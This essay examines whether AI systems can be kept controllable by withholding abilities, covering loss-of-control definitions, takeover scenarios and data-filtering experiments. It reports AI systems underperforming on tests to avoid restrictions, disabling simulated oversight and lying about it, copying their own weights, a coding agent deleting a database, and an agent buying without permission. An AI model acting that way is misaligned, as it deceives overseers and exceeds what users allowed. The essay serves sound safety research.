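# Can withholding abilities keep an AI system controllable?

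## The argument and the ideas it rests on

AI capability control is the practice of keeping an AI system safe by limiting what it can do, rather than by shaping its goals. The name comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* dealt with how to control machines far cleverer than people. In one version of the idea, developers could decide never to give a system an ability it would need to escape human control, such as independent action, long-range planning or knowledge of a dangerous field. The system might then have many faults, including goals nobody intended, and still be unable to escape. Much of the dispute is about whether it could escape in some other way, without the missing ability.

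### The premises

Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. An AI system needs certain abilities to become uncontrollable, meaning able to bring about a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it.
2. At least one of those abilities is indispensable: every route to that situation depends on it.
3. Developers can withhold that ability and still have a useful system.
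4. The ability stays missing for as long as anyone runs the system.
5. Therefore the system stays controllable.

If the four premises are true, the conclusion follows whatever the system's goals are, which is most of the argument's appeal. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a survey of the evidence written with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It lists three things that would have to be present for loss of control: sufficient abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives the system the opportunity. It also describes how to get the tendencies right as an open scientific problem. If loss of control requires all three, taking away the abilities would be enough by itself to prevent it.

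The premises are different kinds of claim, so they need different evidence. It is almost a truism that a system needs some abilities to escape, but people can learn which ones only from scenarios that spell out each step. Few such scenarios exist. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate the economic damage.

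Calling an ability indispensable is a much stronger claim. An ability is indispensable only if every route to loss of control requires it, and there may be no such ability even if each route is very demanding. One route might need skill at breaking into computers, and another might need only skill at persuading an employee to open the door. A survey of known routes can therefore support the premise that an ability is indispensable but cannot prove it, while a single complete route that does not need the ability refutes it. Bengio and colleagues report that experts do not agree on which combination of abilities, or what level of them, loss of control would require.

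As a fallback, developers could withhold several abilities, chosen so that every route requires at least one of them. This makes the second premise easier to satisfy but the third harder, since each additional ability withheld makes the system less useful.

The usefulness premise is the easiest to test by experiment. Researchers can remove an ability, then measure how much of it is gone and how well the system still does everything else. Both results have to be good to support the premise. A short experiment cannot settle the last premise, that the ability stays missing, because someone may restore the ability later. Evidence on this premise comes from deliberate attempts to restore the ability and from how companies behave once a competitor starts selling the unrestricted version. A successful restoration is strong evidence against the premise, while a failed attempt supports it only in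 proportion to the effort made.

### What "loss of control" means

Two definitions of loss of control are especially important because large groups of experts negotiated them, but they differ. In the first International AI Safety Report, of January 2025, loss of control meant that one or more systems were running "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 edition changes the wording slightly, saying that regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The other definition is in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Code's text is online as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. It defines the risk as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and sets no condition about whether they can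 regain that ability.

Stix and colleagues point out that, taken literally, the EU wording covers things that have already happened. A coding system wiped a company's production database after its user had told it to change nothing. OpenAI's Operator, an agent (a system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions itself), bought something without asking when the user had only wanted it to find the cheapest option. People couldn't reliably direct either system, but they had little trouble stopping it. Stix and colleagues doubt that the drafters meant to include such events, since the Code treats loss of control as a "systemic risk", which by definition has a significant impact on the EU market. They prefer to call these events "deviations" and reserve "loss of control" for events that would do roughly $1.4 billion of damage or more, a threshold they adapt from a US government assessment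 of national risks. Of their 12 concrete scenarios, eight are catastrophes that people could eventually contain, and four end in human extinction.

The strength of the argument depends on how loss of control is defined. On the literal EU reading, a system needs hardly any ability to be out of control; access to a saved credit card is enough. The only indispensable ability would then be something like taking actions at all, and withholding that would remove most of what people want agents for. On the stricter reading, the system has to keep going while people try to stop it, which takes far more ability. The more abilities each route to loss of control requires, the more likely it is that all the routes share at least one. The argument is therefore strongest under the 2025 report's definition, in which there is no clear path to regaining control. That definition also requires the system to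 be outside "anyone's" control, so it excludes a model that a thief has stolen and is directing, which is bad but a different problem.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make the more basic complaint in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about losing control seldom explain what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control because AI disrupts things they depend on, even if no AI gains control of anything. AI far less capable than the superhuman machines in Bostrom's book could cause this. Bengio and colleagues set aside a related case, "passive loss of control", in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that their own decisions no longer matter much. The argument for withholding abilities is about systems that would have to escape from someone. Neither kind of loss requires that,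 so withholding an ability needed for escape does little to prevent them.

### How a language model comes by its abilities

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pretraining, the developer has the model predict each next fragment of a vast amount of text and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to Bengio and colleagues. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but no particular way of behaving. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a comparatively small set of examples, or rewards some answers and penalises others, until it follows instructions, does better in some field, or declines certain requests. Developers often add a scaffold, software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a loop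 for acting repeatedly.

The finished weights are a file. Anyone with the file and suitable hardware can run the model and train it further.

"Granting" an ability is a slightly misleading expression, because nobody in this process installs abilities one at a time. A company can decide to connect its assistant to a mail account, but the assistant learns to write persuasive letters because its training text contained many of them. To withhold that skill, a developer has to change the text or the training.

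### Capability, propensity, affordance, permission

Take an assistant that can write email but has no mail account.

An AI system's *capability* is what it can do when people prompt it well and give it what it needs, whether or not it normally does it. For example, an email assistant has the capability to write email and, very likely, to write dishonest email. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical version of this definition, in which a system has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". This condition distinguishes having a competence from displaying it. "Tried" is in quotation marks because the definition doesn't depend on whether a machine really tries.

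The assistant's *propensity* is what it tends to do in ordinary use. For example, it might write overly long messages, flatter the recipient, and refuse to write a message that would trick someone out of a password. A new round of fine-tuning could change all of this while leaving its capabilities much the same.

An *affordance* is a resource or opportunity for acting on the world. This assistant may know perfectly well how a mail program works, but it lacks the affordance of a mail account. In its lists of risk sources, the EU Code puts the ability to use tools under capabilities and access to tools under affordances.

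If the company connects an account but only lets the assistant save drafts, which a person must send, the assistant has gained the affordance but lacks a *permission*, which is an authorisation to do something with an affordance it has. Stix and colleagues give a similar example of a system that can read posts on a social media site but may not publish any.

Apollo Research arranges most of these ideas in a causal order. A system's capabilities, propensities and available affordances lead to its behaviour, which leads to effects in the world. Someone who wants to prevent an effect can therefore intervene at several points, and it's easy to lose track of which point a given safeguard acts on.

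### Absent, refused or fenced off

Three AI assistants can have identical records of never sending a fraudulent email, for different reasons. The first was trained only on weather records and cannot write an email. The second writes excellent emails, but its developer fine-tuned it to decline anything fraudulent. The third would write a fraudulent email on request but has no email account to send it from.

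| Situation | What happens when a user asks for the fraud | What would make the fraud possible |
|---|---|---|
| The ability is absent | The assistant fails, however skilfully the user asks | Teaching it to write |
| The ability is present, but the assistant refuses | The assistant declines | A clever prompt, or fine-tuning that undoes the refusal |
| The ability is present, but fenced off | The assistant writes a letter that goes nowhere | A mail account, or a person willing to copy the letter out |

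People confuse these cases partly because ordinary tests don't distinguish them. A model that can't write fraudulent letters and a model that refuses to would both score zero on a test of writing them. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) criticises tests of propensity for similarly mixing up a model's tendencies with its capabilities or its refusal mechanisms. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. Developers who sign the EU Code therefore promise to draw out a model's full abilities when they test it, using methods that include better prompts, scaffolds and fine-tuning. A model that still fails probably lacks the ability, though a better tester may yet draw it out.

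Only the weather assistant strictly fits the phrase "never granted". The refusing assistant still has the ability in its weights, and fine-tuning has changed when it uses that ability. This matters a great deal once someone else has the weights, because they can fine-tune the model too. Unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a model that has already learned it, falls somewhere between absence and refusal. Researchers would need experiments to determine which of the two it resembles more.

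The fenced-off assistant is a less obvious case. It has the capability, but somebody has withheld the mail account, perhaps by never connecting one. According to Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, affordances determine which capabilities a system has the opportunity to express. If every route to loss of control needs some kind of access, then withholding the access would serve the argument as well as withholding a skill would. A company can also check whether an account exists far more easily than it can check what billions of weights encode. But the barrier lies outside the system, so any employee with the right password can remove it in a minute, perhaps because the assistant persuaded them to.

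So the argument comes in two forms, one about capabilities and one about access (affordances and permissions). Training a system to refuse may be valuable, but it belongs to neither form.

### Boxing and stunting

Bostrom's book already describes both forms. He divided the methods for controlling a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds in practically every field, into *motivation selection*, which means giving it acceptable goals, and *capability control*, which means limiting what it can do. *Superintelligence Safety* (2019), a paper that treats the problem as one of software requirements, reproduces definitions of the main methods. Boxing confines the system so that it can affect the outside world "only through some restricted preapproved channel". Stunting constrains its cognitive capabilities or its ability to affect key internal processes. In the terms above, boxing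 withholds access and stunting withholds capability. Bostrom also counted incentives and tripwires as capability control, though neither withholds access or capability. Incentives reward the system for cooperating, and a tripwire shuts it down once it shows signs of danger.

Boxing limits a system's usefulness. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 13* summarise the chapter as saying that a system has to interact with the world to be of any use, and that small interactions are hard to eliminate. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) notes that sealing the machine in a metal cage that blocks all signals would also mean forgoing the benefits of having built it.

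Bostrom saw a dilemma in stunting a system's intelligence. A system stunted too little is still clever enough to improve itself beyond anyone's control, while one stunted too much is harmless but useless. There may be a right amount in between, but nobody has a good way to find it. Restricting the system's information instead doesn't obviously help, since a strong enough system may infer a great deal from very little.

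The dilemma is most severe if one thinks of intelligence as a single quantity. The reading-group notes include the question of whether it matters that an AI will have many capabilities, each at its own level, and the discussion that followed anticipated some of the modern debate. One commenter proposed a list of forbidden subjects, including weapons, chip design, genetics and programming languages, and imagined a pleasant household robot that knew too little about technology to do harm if it escaped. Another doubted that one could forbid programming languages, because understanding structure is probably part of general intelligence. The proposer also conceded that a moderately superintelligent robot with internet access would need only "several weeks" to learn hacking. Withholding one ability is a better idea than reducing intelligence overall, but it works only if the ability can be separated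 from the others and the system doesn't reacquire it.

Alfonseca and colleagues reach a similar dilemma through mathematics. Suppose a procedure Harm(R, D) could determine, for every program R and input D, whether running R on D would harm humans. Take any program T with input I, and build a new program that first runs T on I, harmlessly, and then executes an instruction HarmHumans. The new program harms humans exactly when T stops. We could therefore use Harm to determine whether any given program stops on a given input, but Alan Turing and Alonzo Church showed in the 1930s that no procedure can do this for all programs. So no general test for harmfulness exists, and a guard who relies on such a test to decide what a superintelligence may run cannot succeed in every case.

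The proof is correct, but it assumes that the machine's language contains the instruction HarmHumans. Withholding abilities is an attempt to make that assumption false. If no program the machine can run can do the harm, nobody needs a test for harmful programs. Alfonseca and colleagues consider restricted programs, which engineers can sometimes prove safe, but reject them as useless for superintelligence. They argue that a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change must take in the state of the world and be able to run any computation. The usefulness premise concerns whether a machine needs that much generality to be worth having.

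## Which abilities an uncontrollable AI would need

Nobody knows every way an AI system could escape control, so researchers have listed abilities that would help a system escape, mostly by imagining how an escape might go. Their lists overlap a good deal, but even an ability on every list is unnecessary if a system could escape without it.

### Three lists

Much later work starts from nine "dangerous capabilities" that Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, urged developers to test for. Their group included researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, three of the leading AI companies. Four of the nine are roughly what they sound like: deception, persuasion and manipulation, cyber-offence (breaking into computer systems and evading detection there), and weapons acquisition. The other five have more specific definitions:

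- Political strategy is the social modelling and planning that it takes to gain and use influence among many political actors.
- Long-horizon planning means making plans with many interdependent steps, adapting them to obstacles, and managing this in unfamiliar settings without much trial and error.
- AI development covers building new AI systems and improving existing ones. An assistant that makes human AI developers much more productive also counts.
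- Situational awareness is a model's knowledge that it is a model, of its likely surroundings (such as who trained it and where its servers are), and of whether it is in training, in testing or in real use.
- Self-proliferation covers breaking out of the local environment, copying code and weights elsewhere, earning money, and renting computers to run many more AI systems.

In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues give a table of seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, which they call non-exhaustive. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, extracted eight "properties" from published accounts of how control might be lost. Lined up, the lists look like this:

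| | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Uuk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting alone | Long-horizon planning | Agentic capabilities | Agency |
| Deceiving | Deception | Deception | Strategic deception |
| Persuading | Persuasion and manipulation | Persuasion | Persuasion |
| Knowing its own situation | Situational awareness | Situational awareness | Situational awareness |
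| Copying itself | Self-proliferation | Autonomous replication and adaptation | Autonomous replication |
| On this list only | Cyber-offence, political strategy, weapons acquisition, AI development | Theory of mind, oversight evasion | Goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking, self-preservation |

Five abilities recur on all three lists, but I wouldn't be right to call that three independent votes.

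Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-wrote the 2023 list, and Uuk and colleagues drew on his work among other threat models. The overlap reflects the worries of one fairly close community of researchers.

The lists differ largely because they were made for different purposes. Shevlane and colleagues were concerned with people misusing systems as well as with systems escaping, so weapons acquisition belongs on their list whether or not it helps a system escape. The last three entries on Uuk and colleagues' list are closer to propensities than to capabilities. Goal misgeneralisation means pursuing an unintended goal that happened to produce good results in training, reward hacking means exploiting loopholes in the way training scores success, and self-preservation here means resisting shutdown. Removing these would mean changing what a system tends to do rather than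 withholding an ability.

Oversight evasion has the opposite problem. It is indispensable almost by definition, since a system that has no way around its overseers is still under their control. But a developer cannot withhold it directly, because a system might evade oversight by hacking the monitor, lying to it or persuading an employee to switch it off. Cyber-offence is much easier to identify and remove, but it is also much easier for a system to do without. In general, the more broadly one describes an ability, the more likely it is to be indispensable and the harder it is to withhold. Shevlane and colleagues left out generic abilities such as understanding text and browsing the internet, though they thought these might be relevant too. Every route to escaping control may well depend on understanding text, but a language model without that ability would be useless.

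### What it takes to seek power

In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what would have to be true of an AI for it to rationally try to take over the world, and sorts the answers into three groups.

The first group concerns agency. The AI must be able to plan, its plans must drive its behaviour, and it must carry them out coherently. Carlsmith points out that people often fail to follow through on their plans, for instance by resolving to go to the gym every day and then not going. The plans the AI considers must also include plans for takeover, so it has to know enough about the world to recognise them.

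An uncontrollable AI would also need to care about bringing about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and then help it achieve that outcome. An AI that cares only about delivering coffee in the next five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than that.

Finally, the AI's incentives have to favour the attempt. They depend on its chance of success, how bad it would consider failure, how much it would gain compared with its best peaceful option, and how averse it is to the necessary steps, such as lying.

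Only planning, coherent execution and knowledge of the world are abilities in the sense that matters for withholding. Carlsmith gives a reason why an attempt would fail without them, which is a better argument that they are indispensable than any overlap between lists. Uuk and colleagues reach a similar view from the literature, calling autonomy a necessary condition for loss of control and agency integral to every threat model they identified.

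Planning is necessary partly because some definitions require it. Carlsmith counts an AI as seeking takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. Uuk and colleagues likewise consider only systems that seek power. The International AI Safety Report's definition of loss of control doesn't mention plans, and Stix and colleagues allow for "pure malfunctions", failures that involve no misaligned goal, as a possible trigger. A computer worm copies itself from machine to machine without planning, and some worms have been very hard to eradicate. A system that doesn't plan would probably lose to people who were determined to stop it, so planning is a strong candidate for a necessary ability on routes where people fight back, but a weaker one elsewhere.

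The ability to make and carry out plans is the one most likely to be indispensable to an uncontrollable AI, and it is also one of the hardest to withhold from a system that people still want to use. Carlsmith's examples of what people will want from AI include planning a birthday party, designing and running an experiment, and managing a company, all of which require the same planning and execution that a takeover would.

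### Why the number of routes matters

If a route to escaping control requires planning, deception and cyber-offence, withholding any one of these abilities closes it. But the system needs only one open route, so withholding abilities works only if it closes every route.

Let *A(r)* be the set of abilities that route *r* requires, and let *W* be the set of abilities that developers withhold. Then *W* closes every route if and only if it contains at least one ability from each *A(r)*. Mathematicians call such a *W* a hitting set. The indispensable abilities are those common to all the sets *A(r)*. Discovering a new route can shrink this set but never enlarge it, so a claim that an ability is indispensable can only get weaker as people think of more routes.

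In some scenarios, an AI system may need very few abilities to become uncontrollable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes the possibility that people deliberately release a highly agentic system. Such a system would not need to deceive its developers or steal its own weights to escape.

The number of routes also depends on how powerful the system is. Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk relies heavily on the assumption that some AIs could take over very easily, by a very wide variety of methods. If an AI could succeed only through a few mechanisms, such as hacking data centres or lying to people, those would be easier to block. He is writing about inhibitions in the AI's motives, but the point also applies to missing abilities. Withholding abilities looks most promising for systems of moderate power and least promising for the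 superintelligence Bostrom had in mind.

There is some experimental work on whether the ingredients of loss of control combine in this all-or-nothing way. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used 29 sets of tests to score 13 models on misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They multiplied the three scores together, so that a zero on any factor would make the total zero. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases, counting a failure only when a model completed a harmful objective and a monitoring model missed it. The combined score correlated with the models' average failure rates at 0.84 (where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship), and at 0.57 when they compared individual models on individual scenarios.

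GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro failed more often, so capability alone did not explain the results. Huang and colleagues trace the difference to monitoring evasion, which fits the idea that loss of control needs several things at once. The study is weaker support for withholding a particular ability, because the researchers did not remove a capability and see whether the failures stopped. Their remedies were fine-tuning against bad motives and better monitoring. They also built the scenarios from the same 13 aspects that they used for the score, so some correlation between scores and failures is unsurprising.

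### Breaking every scenario

TakeOverBench is a website that connects scenarios to required abilities, which makes it possible to work out a hitting set. Two organisations that campaign on AI risk, PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, launched it in January 2026. TakeOverBench takes its abilities from the list by Shevlane and colleagues and describes four scenarios:

| Scenario | Abilities required |
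|---|---|
| AI uses weapons of mass destruction | Seven, including situational awareness, long-horizon planning, cyber-offence and self-proliferation |
| AI uses persuasion and manipulation | Six, including the same four |
| AI improves itself | AI development |
| AIs in powerful positions collude | Long-horizon planning, situational awareness and political strategy |

The self-improvement scenario requires only AI development, so that ability must be withheld. The collusion scenario doesn't require AI development, so blocking it means withholding at least one more ability. Withholding either long-horizon planning or situational awareness would block the collusion, weapons and persuasion scenarios. The smallest set of abilities to withhold therefore consists of AI development and one of those two. Political strategy could be the second ability only if the weapons and persuasion scenarios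 each require either political strategy or AI development.

On this map, withholding any single ability would not rule out an uncontrollable AI, but withholding either of two pairs would. Both pairs would be hard to withhold. AI companies very much want systems that can do AI research, and they already use them for a growing share of it. Long-horizon planning is what makes an agent worth paying for. Giving up situational awareness looks like less of a commercial sacrifice, but Bengio and colleagues describe research into whether it can be prevented as still at an early stage.

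The answer also depends on how each ability is defined. If a system had to improve itself over months without human help, it would surely need long-horizon planning, so withholding planning alone would prevent all four scenarios. But the 2023 definition of AI development includes assistants that speed up human developers, and those developers can do the planning. Shevlane and colleagues note more generally that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply a missing ability.

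A list of required abilities may also cover only what a system needs at the start. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving* describes repeated improvement that leads to autonomy, resources and influence. The system may need planning by the end, but it can acquire that along the way. AI development is unusual among the listed abilities because a system that has it might acquire any others its developers withheld.

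TakeOverBench doesn't present its four scenarios as complete. Its page on the collusion scenario, *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, calls the scenario "one of the many possible ways" in which a takeover may happen. The launch announcement, *Releasing TakeOverBench.com* (Otto, 2026), adds that such threat models have had little serious academic attention. A fifth scenario that needed neither AI development nor planning would overturn the result. The two-ability answer is best read as a minimum. Given these four scenarios, anyone who proposes withholding just one ability has to explain which list of required abilities is wrong.

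### How good the evidence is

Uuk and colleagues assessed how well existing experiments support the claim that AI systems have these properties. They graded 19 studies, some of which covered more than one property, making 25 pairings of a study with a property.

Three authors independently rated each pairing on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure, content validity is whether it covers the whole property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They scored each kind as reasonable, caution or insufficient, and settled disagreements by majority vote. If any score was "insufficient", they classed the evidence as speculative. Otherwise, a majority of "caution" scores made it weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the findings pointed, and a majority of "reasonable"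 scores made it highly plausible or highly implausible.

Six of the eight properties were rated weakly plausible: agency, goal misgeneralisation, persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception. Autonomous replication was rated speculative because one of its two studies found evidence for it and the other found evidence against it. Situational awareness was rated weakly implausible. No study was rated "reasonable" for external validity.

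The overall verdict on loss of control was also "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control. For the most dangerous properties, Uuk and colleagues suspect that responsible researchers may never get much better evidence, since a fully realistic test of whether a system can escape would involve giving it a chance to escape. The grades also depend on how strictly the evidence is scored. With stricter scoring, only strategic deception would remain weakly plausible, and six of the other seven properties would be speculative. With more generous scoring, agency and strategic deception would be highly plausible.

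Such grades can go out of date quickly, as the one for situational awareness shows. One of the studies that counted against this ability used the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, and covered only models from 2024 or earlier. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scores 85% on the same dataset, according to TakeOverBench's *Benchmarks* page. A high score doesn't prove that a model has situational awareness, because the model might have memorised facts about itself without being able to use them. Uuk and colleagues were cautious about the positive studies partly for this reason. However, Bengio and colleagues reported in early 2026 that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests.

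All the systems in the graded studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the record since then is uneven:

- Planning has moved fastest, at least in software. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues still described agents as losing track of longer tasks, but by the end of the year the strongest models were often finishing jobs that take a skilled engineer a day or more.
- Cyber-offence has arrived too. The Singapore Consensus names Anthropic's Claude Mythos as a system with frontier-level skill, and *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public information, cites reports of AI finding previously unknown software vulnerabilities without human steering.
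- For deception, models have disabled simulated oversight in laboratory settings and then made false statements about it, according to Bengio and colleagues.
- Self-replication is patchier. In one laboratory study a model copied what it had been told were its own weights to new servers, but models at the start of 2026 could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power.
- Political strategy lags behind. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank of that name, observes that AI can produce propaganda at scale, but that real influence also takes an audience and access to platforms.

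The Singapore Consensus treats results like these as evidence about component abilities, not as evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control. Bengio and colleagues similarly argue that a system would have to combine several abilities, in sequence, over long periods and in the real world. Having each ability separately does not guarantee that a system can combine them in this way.

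None of this evidence directly shows that an ability is indispensable, because the studies test only whether systems have it. To show that it is indispensable, researchers would have to remove it from an otherwise capable system and find that the system could no longer become uncontrollable by any route, including routes that nobody had suggested to it.

### The missing thresholds

Given these gaps, Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research judged the role of capabilities and propensities in loss of control to be too poorly understood to base practical advice on. They based their advice instead on where people deploy a system, what it has access to and what it is allowed to do. They declined to say how capabilities combine or what level of them would be dangerous. The definitions they reviewed differ even on how capable the AI must be. Some writers expect loss of control once AI is more intelligent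 than humans, others write about superintelligence, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell refers only to a "sufficiently capable machine".

Abilities come in degrees, which is a serious problem for withholding. A developer who promises to withhold long-horizon planning has to say how long is too long. The history of TakeOverBench illustrates how unsettled that limit is. The site originally set 100% on its planning scale at tasks that take a human expert eight hours, with the AI succeeding half the time. Thomas Kwa works at METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI agents can complete. In a comment on Otto's announcement, he objected that eight hours was not enough autonomy for a takeover and that METR's working lower bound was 40. He then softened this, calling 40 hours an initial guess at a warning threshold. Within a week the site had adopted 40 hours. Claude Opus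 4.5 now scores 12%, which corresponds to tasks of a little under five hours. On the old scale the same performance would have been 60%.

Thresholds for different abilities probably also depend on each other. A system that is very good at persuasion may need less skill at hacking, so a level of hacking skill that is safe in one model could be dangerous in another. Bengio and colleagues warn that capabilities may interact in ways not yet well understood, which would make it hard to tell when a system had crossed a threshold, even if everyone agreed on one.

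The reply is that people can act sensibly on an incomplete list of abilities. Shevlane and colleagues propose treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that its goals were bad. Applying that rule doesn't require a full theory of loss of control. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that when evidence of a possibly irreversible harm is weak, people should look for better evidence rather than dismiss the harm. If people wait to act until thresholds are agreed, a system could already have crossed them.

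That seems right as a case for caution, but it isn't enough to show that withholding abilities would keep an AI controllable. A warning list has to identify combinations of abilities *sufficient* for disaster, and its other warnings are still valid if it misses one. A list of abilities to withhold has to include something *necessary* for every route to disaster. If it misses a route, the AI could still take that route even if developers withhold everything on the list. Withholding long-horizon planning would block at least three of TakeOverBench's four scenarios. That would greatly reduce the risk if the scenarios are at all realistic, but it wouldn't ensure that the system stays controllable whatever its goals.

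## Keeping knowledge out of a model during training

Knowledge of a particular subject is what developers know best how to withhold from a model. A language model learns chemistry from text about chemistry, so leaving that text out of pretraining should produce a model that never learned the subject. This is called data filtering, and many companies already do some of it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data from a language model's training text, and leaves filters for other specific harms to future work.

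Companies rarely publish enough for outsiders to judge whether their filters work. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that some leading developers mentioned filtering, but none gave precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. The researchers therefore ran their own filtering experiment.

### A blocklist and a classifier

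O'Brien and colleagues, most of them from the research group EleutherAI or the UK government's AI Security Institute, wanted a model that was ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. To avoid handling truly dangerous material they used a stand-in, namely published research on neighbouring topics and a public set of exam questions called WMDP-Bio. Their filter has three steps:

1. Build a blocklist. An existing language model went through 15,231 papers on the unwanted topics and picked out technical terms that ordinary text seldom uses. The researchers dropped terms that were also common in general biology papers, which left 6,178.
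2. Search every training document for those terms. A document with fewer than two of them goes straight into the training set. About 92% of documents passed at this point, and searching for words costs next to nothing.
3. Send the remaining 8% to a classifier, a small language model that has learned from 198,184 labelled documents to estimate whether a text contains the unwanted knowledge. Documents that score above a threshold are thrown out.

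The classifier is used because the blocklist is imprecise. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the unwanted documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly compared two versions of the filter. The strong version skips the classifier and deletes every document the blocklist flags. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training (roughly 35 million) and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used higher-quality text. The weak version treats the main part the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it removed only 4.96%.

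They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. All the models had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), so any difference in their knowledge should come from the filter. Filtering added only 0.83% to the computation needed for training, even with the classifier running throughout.

| | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
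|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Unwanted biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Guessing would score about 25% on either biology test. In the version with hidden choices, the model sees only the question, and the researchers check which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability. The filtered models scored no better than guessing on this version, or barely better. On the multiple-choice version, they scored nine or ten points above guessing, about half the unfiltered model's margin of 18 points.

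Some of that remainder may come from skill at taking tests. On the original WMDP-Bio questions, always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, and three other language models each got at least half right without seeing the questions. O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that all three could guess, but subtler clues may remain.

Filtering hardly changed the model's general scores. This is good evidence that developers can withhold an ability and still have a useful system, at least when the ability is knowledge of one branch of biology. But even the unfiltered model was weak at biology. The researchers had a limited budget, so they trained it only until it passed 50% on the original WMDP-Bio test, and it is weaker than other open models of its size. They showed that a filter can stop a mediocre model from learning a subject it would have learned badly. A much more capable model might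 learn more from the data that remains.

### How long the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the filtering held up by fine-tuning the models on the papers the filter was meant to keep out. Two passes through the papers took about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the weights) and 305 million tokens. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, had consistently failed within several hundred steps. The filtered models were the most resistant in every tampering test but one, and the researchers estimated the improvement at more than tenfold. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not teach the filtered models the withheld knowledge, but it quickly broke the safeguards they were compared with.

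The ten thousand steps of fine-tuning used 305 million tokens, about 0.055% of the 550 billion that each model was originally trained on. O'Brien and colleagues concede that this is "not a very large amount". Someone who can run a hundred steps already has the computers and the expertise, and could run a few thousand more for little money. O'Brien and colleagues put more hope in the scarcity of suitable text. The WMDP papers and questions cost over $200,000 to put together, and genuinely hazardous material might be harder to collect. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that undoing the filter would cost less than $100 for someone who already had the text.

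Fine-tuning also helps tell a missing ability from a hidden one, which is useful even to a company that never releases its weights. If a few examples bring the ability back, it was probably hidden, but a model that needs millions of tokens is probably learning the subject for the first time.

### With the book open

O'Brien and colleagues then tried giving the models the missing knowledge without retraining them. They had another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could answer from memory and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. They tested the models on the questions with and without the abstracts.

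Both the filtered models and the unfiltered one did well when the abstracts were included. The filter had removed facts about biology but not the reading comprehension that this test required.

This is the most serious limit on filtering, but the test was easy because each answer was in a short passage that someone had already found. It doesn't show that a filtered model that can look things up can do an expert's work. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their own field, and that the same may be true of language models. To their knowledge, nobody had tested this directly in large models. A filtered model with a search tool is presumably better than one without, and worse than a model that learned the subject in training, but how much worse is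 unknown.

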